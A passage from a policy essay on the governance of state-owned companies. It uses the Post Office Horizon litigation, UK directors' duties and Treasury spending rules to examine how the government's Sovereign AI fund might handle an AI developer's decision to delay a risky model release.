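The lawsuit had 555 claimants. The judge, Peter Fraser, divided it into several trials and gave his first main judgment on 15 March 2019. He held that the Post Office owed its subpostmasters a duty of good faith and could not simply charge them for every shortfall that Horizon reported. He also wrote that the company sometimes behaved as though it were "answerable only to itself".

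Within days, the board decided to ask Fraser to step down for bias. The second trial, which was about Horizon itself, was still under way. Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court, advised that there were reasonable grounds for the application, and Lord Grabiner, a senior barrister, spoke to the directors in favour of it. Parker stayed out of the decision because he also chaired the agency that runs the courts. Tom Cooper, the government's nominee, did not vote either.

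Fraser refused to step down, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's challenge, finding that it had no substance. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million. Five days after the parties announced the settlement, Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

The Post Office had a stronger commercial reason to fight in 2019 than at either earlier point. Fraser's reading of the contract applied to thousands of subpostmasters, not just the claimants, and it threatened how the company recovered money from its branches. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money on the case, a total that seems to include the settlement.

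The settlement was about £104,000 per claimant, but lawyers and the litigation's funders took most of it, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000. The redress schemes have paid about £124,000 per person on average. Redress has cost 30 times as much as the settlement, mainly because about 25 times as many people have received it. The directors had been defending a case brought by 555 people, but most of the liability was to people who had not sued.

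Cooper's absence from the vote raises a problem for the theory behind nominee directors. The government had placed him on the board to look after its interest as owner, but he took no part in one of the board's most important decisions about Horizon. Ministers did, however, have good reason to avoid appearing to attack a judge.

### What the inquiry has published

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses in person. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report, on compensation and the harm to subpostmasters, in July 2025. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors while the company maintained that its data was always accurate. That finding mainly concerns the version of Horizon in use until 2010, before the three board decisions.

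Williams has not yet published his conclusions about the directors. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said in June 2026 that the rest of the report could appear in September at the earliest, and that even this looked very unlikely. The second volume does not appear to have come out by early December. Until it does, the evidence about the board consists of minutes, emails and the directors' own testimony, which Williams may read differently.

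### What British directors owe

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must take into account, among other things:

- the long-term consequences of the decision;
- the interests of employees;
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others;
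- the effect on the community and the environment;
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct.

British directors must consider matters like these, which is optional for Canadian directors. The Post Office clearly had a business relationship with the subpostmasters, so its directors had to consider their interests, but did not have to put them above the company's.

Success is harder to define when a government is the only shareholder. For a commercial company it usually means a long-term increase in value, but for a state-owned company it can include public purposes, if the owner makes them clear. The government had told the Post Office to keep a national network of branches and rely less on subsidy. It could also have told the company to treat subpostmasters fairly, which would have given the directors another aim to weigh against the cost of admitting the system was faulty.

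Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Every director must meet the standard expected of someone in the same role, and those with special expertise must meet a higher one. Directors can rely on managers and lawyers, but must supervise them and stay informed. As in Canada, a company cannot excuse its directors in advance from liability for carelessness.

British courts defer to directors much as they would under a business judgment rule, although they have no formal one. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), the Privy Council said that courts do not hear appeals on the merits of honest management decisions. In *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023), the High Court similarly refused to let an environmental charity with 27 shares sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy. The judge reasoned that directors have to balance many considerations,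 and that the charity had not shown that the strategy fell outside the range of decisions a reasonable board could make.

Under these rules, the attempt to remove Fraser may be the easiest of the three decisions to defend. It was a serious mistake, but the directors considered it and took advice from lawyers whom few boards would feel able to contradict. Their conduct in July 2013 is harder to defend, because they had just learned of defects in a system on which the company had based prosecutions, and they did not question the lawyer waiting outside.

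Directors owe both duties to the company, so the subpostmasters cannot sue them for a breach. The Post Office's board could have brought a claim, or the business secretary could have asked a court for permission to bring a derivative suit. Neither appears to have done so. The usual time limit is six years, so even for the 2019 decision it ran out in March 2025, unless there was fraud or concealment. The business secretary had a reason not to sue, because a trial would have examined what the government's nominee knew.

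### Managing Public Money and the ministerial direction

*Managing Public Money* is the Treasury's handbook on public spending. Under it, an accounting officer must be satisfied that spending has legal authority, meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects, gives good value and can work in practice. If a minister wants to go ahead with something that fails one of these tests, the procedure is as follows:

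1. The accounting officer explains the objection and asks the minister for a written direction.
2. If the minister gives one, the official must carry it out, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision.
3. The official sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament and normally alerts the Commons committee on public spending.
4. The department publishes the exchange, though it can wait if the matter is confidential.

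The government has used this procedure to buy into a technology company. In June 2020 the business department's acting permanent secretary, Sam Beckett, objected to paying US$500 million for a share of OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite operator, because the government might lose the entire investment. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, directed her to proceed. OneWeb later merged with the French company Eutelsat, in which the government now has a 10.9% stake and a board seat, according to UK Government Investments.

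A ministerial direction binds the official who controls the money, while a Canadian cabinet directive binds the directors of a Crown corporation. Neither would have exposed the Post Office's decisions, because the company ran the litigation itself, so no official had to object to the spending and no minister had to order it. There appears to be no direction about the case.

The accounting officer could still have asked whether the litigation was good value, because the taxpayer stood behind the company. Refusing to pay can appear to save public money when nobody has estimated the liability, so in 2019 answering that question would have meant comparing the cost of fighting with the cost of settling, including claims from subpostmasters who had not sued yet.

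The rules can also slow compensation down. Some schemes offer claimants a fixed £75,000 because investigating each claim would take years, though some claimants may be unable to prove they lost that much. An accounting officer could reasonably hesitate over such an offer, but a direction lets the minister make it and accept the blame if some people receive too much.

### What has happened to the directors

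The consequences so far have mostly been for reputations and careers.

| Person | Role | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Paula Vennells | Chief executive, 2012–2019 | Left the boards of the retailers Morrisons and Dunelm in 2021; lost her CBE, a state honour, in 2024 |
| Alice Perkins | Chair, 2011–2015 | No formal sanction |
| Tim Parker | Chair, 2015–2022 | No formal sanction |
| Richard Callard and Tom Cooper | Government nominees, 2014–2018 and 2018–2023 | No formal sanction |
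| Jane MacLeod | General counsel, 2015–2019, not a director | Faces a disciplinary tribunal for solicitors |

MacLeod's case concerns her refusal to give oral evidence to the inquiry, not her advice to the board. She lives in Australia, and Williams had no adequate way to compel her to appear. Computer Weekly reports that the solicitors' regulator is still investigating matters directly related to Horizon.

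The government can ask a court to disqualify someone from serving as a company director if it considers this to be in the public interest. It does not appear to have done so for any of the Post Office's directors. Criminal charges are still possible, but the police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending any, according to Post Office Scandal. By then, at least 13 years will have passed since Clarke's advice.

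### Who decides for the Sovereign AI Unit

The British government now also invests in AI companies. Its Sovereign AI Unit, created in 2025, runs a £500 million fund that began investing in April 2026. According to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the unit makes early-stage investments of up to £10 million, on market terms and alongside private investors.

British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, holds the shares. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said in *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that an investment committee takes the vast majority of decisions and the company's board may decide exceptional cases. In another parliamentary answer, he said that the committee reports to the board every month. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite, and answer to Parliament for it, but they do not normally choose the investments. Narayan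 also said that the committee's chair is a civil servant who must stand aside if a personal or financial interest conflicts with a decision.

It is less clear which accounting officer answers for the fund. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, listed British Technology Investments as a public body sponsored by the department. Such bodies normally have their own accounting officer, and the permanent secretary usually remains ultimately responsible. But eight days later the government announced that it was breaking up the department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department now share governance of the fund. Parliament needs one named official to hold accountable, because two officials who share responsibility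 for an investment can each assume that the other is monitoring it.

The same reorganisation moved the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The department also helps to govern the fund. Having both roles in one department could be useful if the fund asked the institute to test a company's models before investing, but officials would also have a reason to hope for good results. They should at least publish how they keep the two roles apart.

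The fund's holdings are small. In November 2026 it invested in the chip designer Fractile, in a round that valued the company at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If the fund kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it owns less than 0.2% of Fractile. The fund does not disclose how much it puts into each company, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, and it has not announced any board seats or vetoes.

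Ineffable Intelligence is the investment closest to a conventional state-backed developer. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says the company is building systems that learn for themselves instead of repeating patterns in human data. The state-owned British Business Bank also invested. If Ineffable is a British company, sections 172 and 174 apply to its directors, while *Managing Public Money* binds only the officials who bought the shares.

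The government wants more from the fund than a good return. Narayan said the government will judge value for money by whether the fund helps important AI companies grow and stay in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the industry. None of these aims covers how safely the companies behave. The fund invests in businesses that sell safety testing, but this does not make its other companies test their own products.

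The government can probably influence start-ups most through computing power. Its fund offers them up to a million processor hours on public supercomputers, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. The government could require safety tests in return and withdraw access if a company skipped them, whereas a 0.2% shareholding gives no comparable control.

### The three-month delay in Britain

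Suppose a British developer in which the fund holds 0.2% faces the decision in the standard example, with the amounts in pounds. (Few start-ups could lose £200 million of revenue in three months, so it would have to be one that has grown.)

The directors could lawfully release the model or wait. As in Canada, they should record how any delay serves the company. If they release the model, they should record that they considered the community, because section 172 requires them to consider it. After an incident, any shareholder, however few shares they held, could ask a court for permission to bring a derivative suit. Carelessness would be enough to make the directors liable.

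The delay would cost the fund about £280,000, or 0.2% of the company's net cost. The public would avoid £240 million of expected harm, so the government should want the company to wait. The government could offer the company a grant of £140 million to cover its net cost. If the accounting officer thought the 2% estimate was too weak to justify the grant, the minister could formally direct the officer to pay it, and Parliament would learn that the minister had decided to rely on the estimate.

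Time would be the main obstacle, because the company might release the model before the money arrived. Before the break-up, grants of more than £40 million needed approval from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's investment committee, and the Treasury had to approve anything novel or contentious. Britain's subsidy law, which applies instead of the EU's rules, accepts preventing harm to outsiders as a reason for a subsidy. But a grant this large might need a review by the competition authority's advisers, which takes about six weeks.

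If the state owned the developer outright, as it owns the Post Office, a published safety objective would let the directors treat a delay as part of the company's success without needing a grant. If the only published objective were to need less subsidy, the £200 million of lost revenue would count against the directors, and they would get no credit for the £240 million of avoided harm.

The standard example concerns a model that nobody is using yet. The Post Office's problem was a system already in use, where fixing the fault also meant admitting past harm. Suppose the model has been on sale for a year and has already cost its users £500 million. Admitting the fault and withdrawing the model for three months would cost the company £700 million, made up of £500 million in compensation and £200 million in lost revenue. If the company denies the fault, users lose another £1 billion over the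 following years, and it has to pay them £1.5 billion in all if the truth comes out. (All the figures for users' losses are invented.)

Denial also leaves the 2% risk of a serious incident, which has an expected cost to the company of £60 million. A board that considers only the company's money will therefore deny the fault if it puts the chance of exposure below about 43% (£640 million divided by £1.5 billion). An owner that also counts users' losses would admit the fault whatever the chance of exposure, because users lose the extra £1 billion even if the fault is never exposed.
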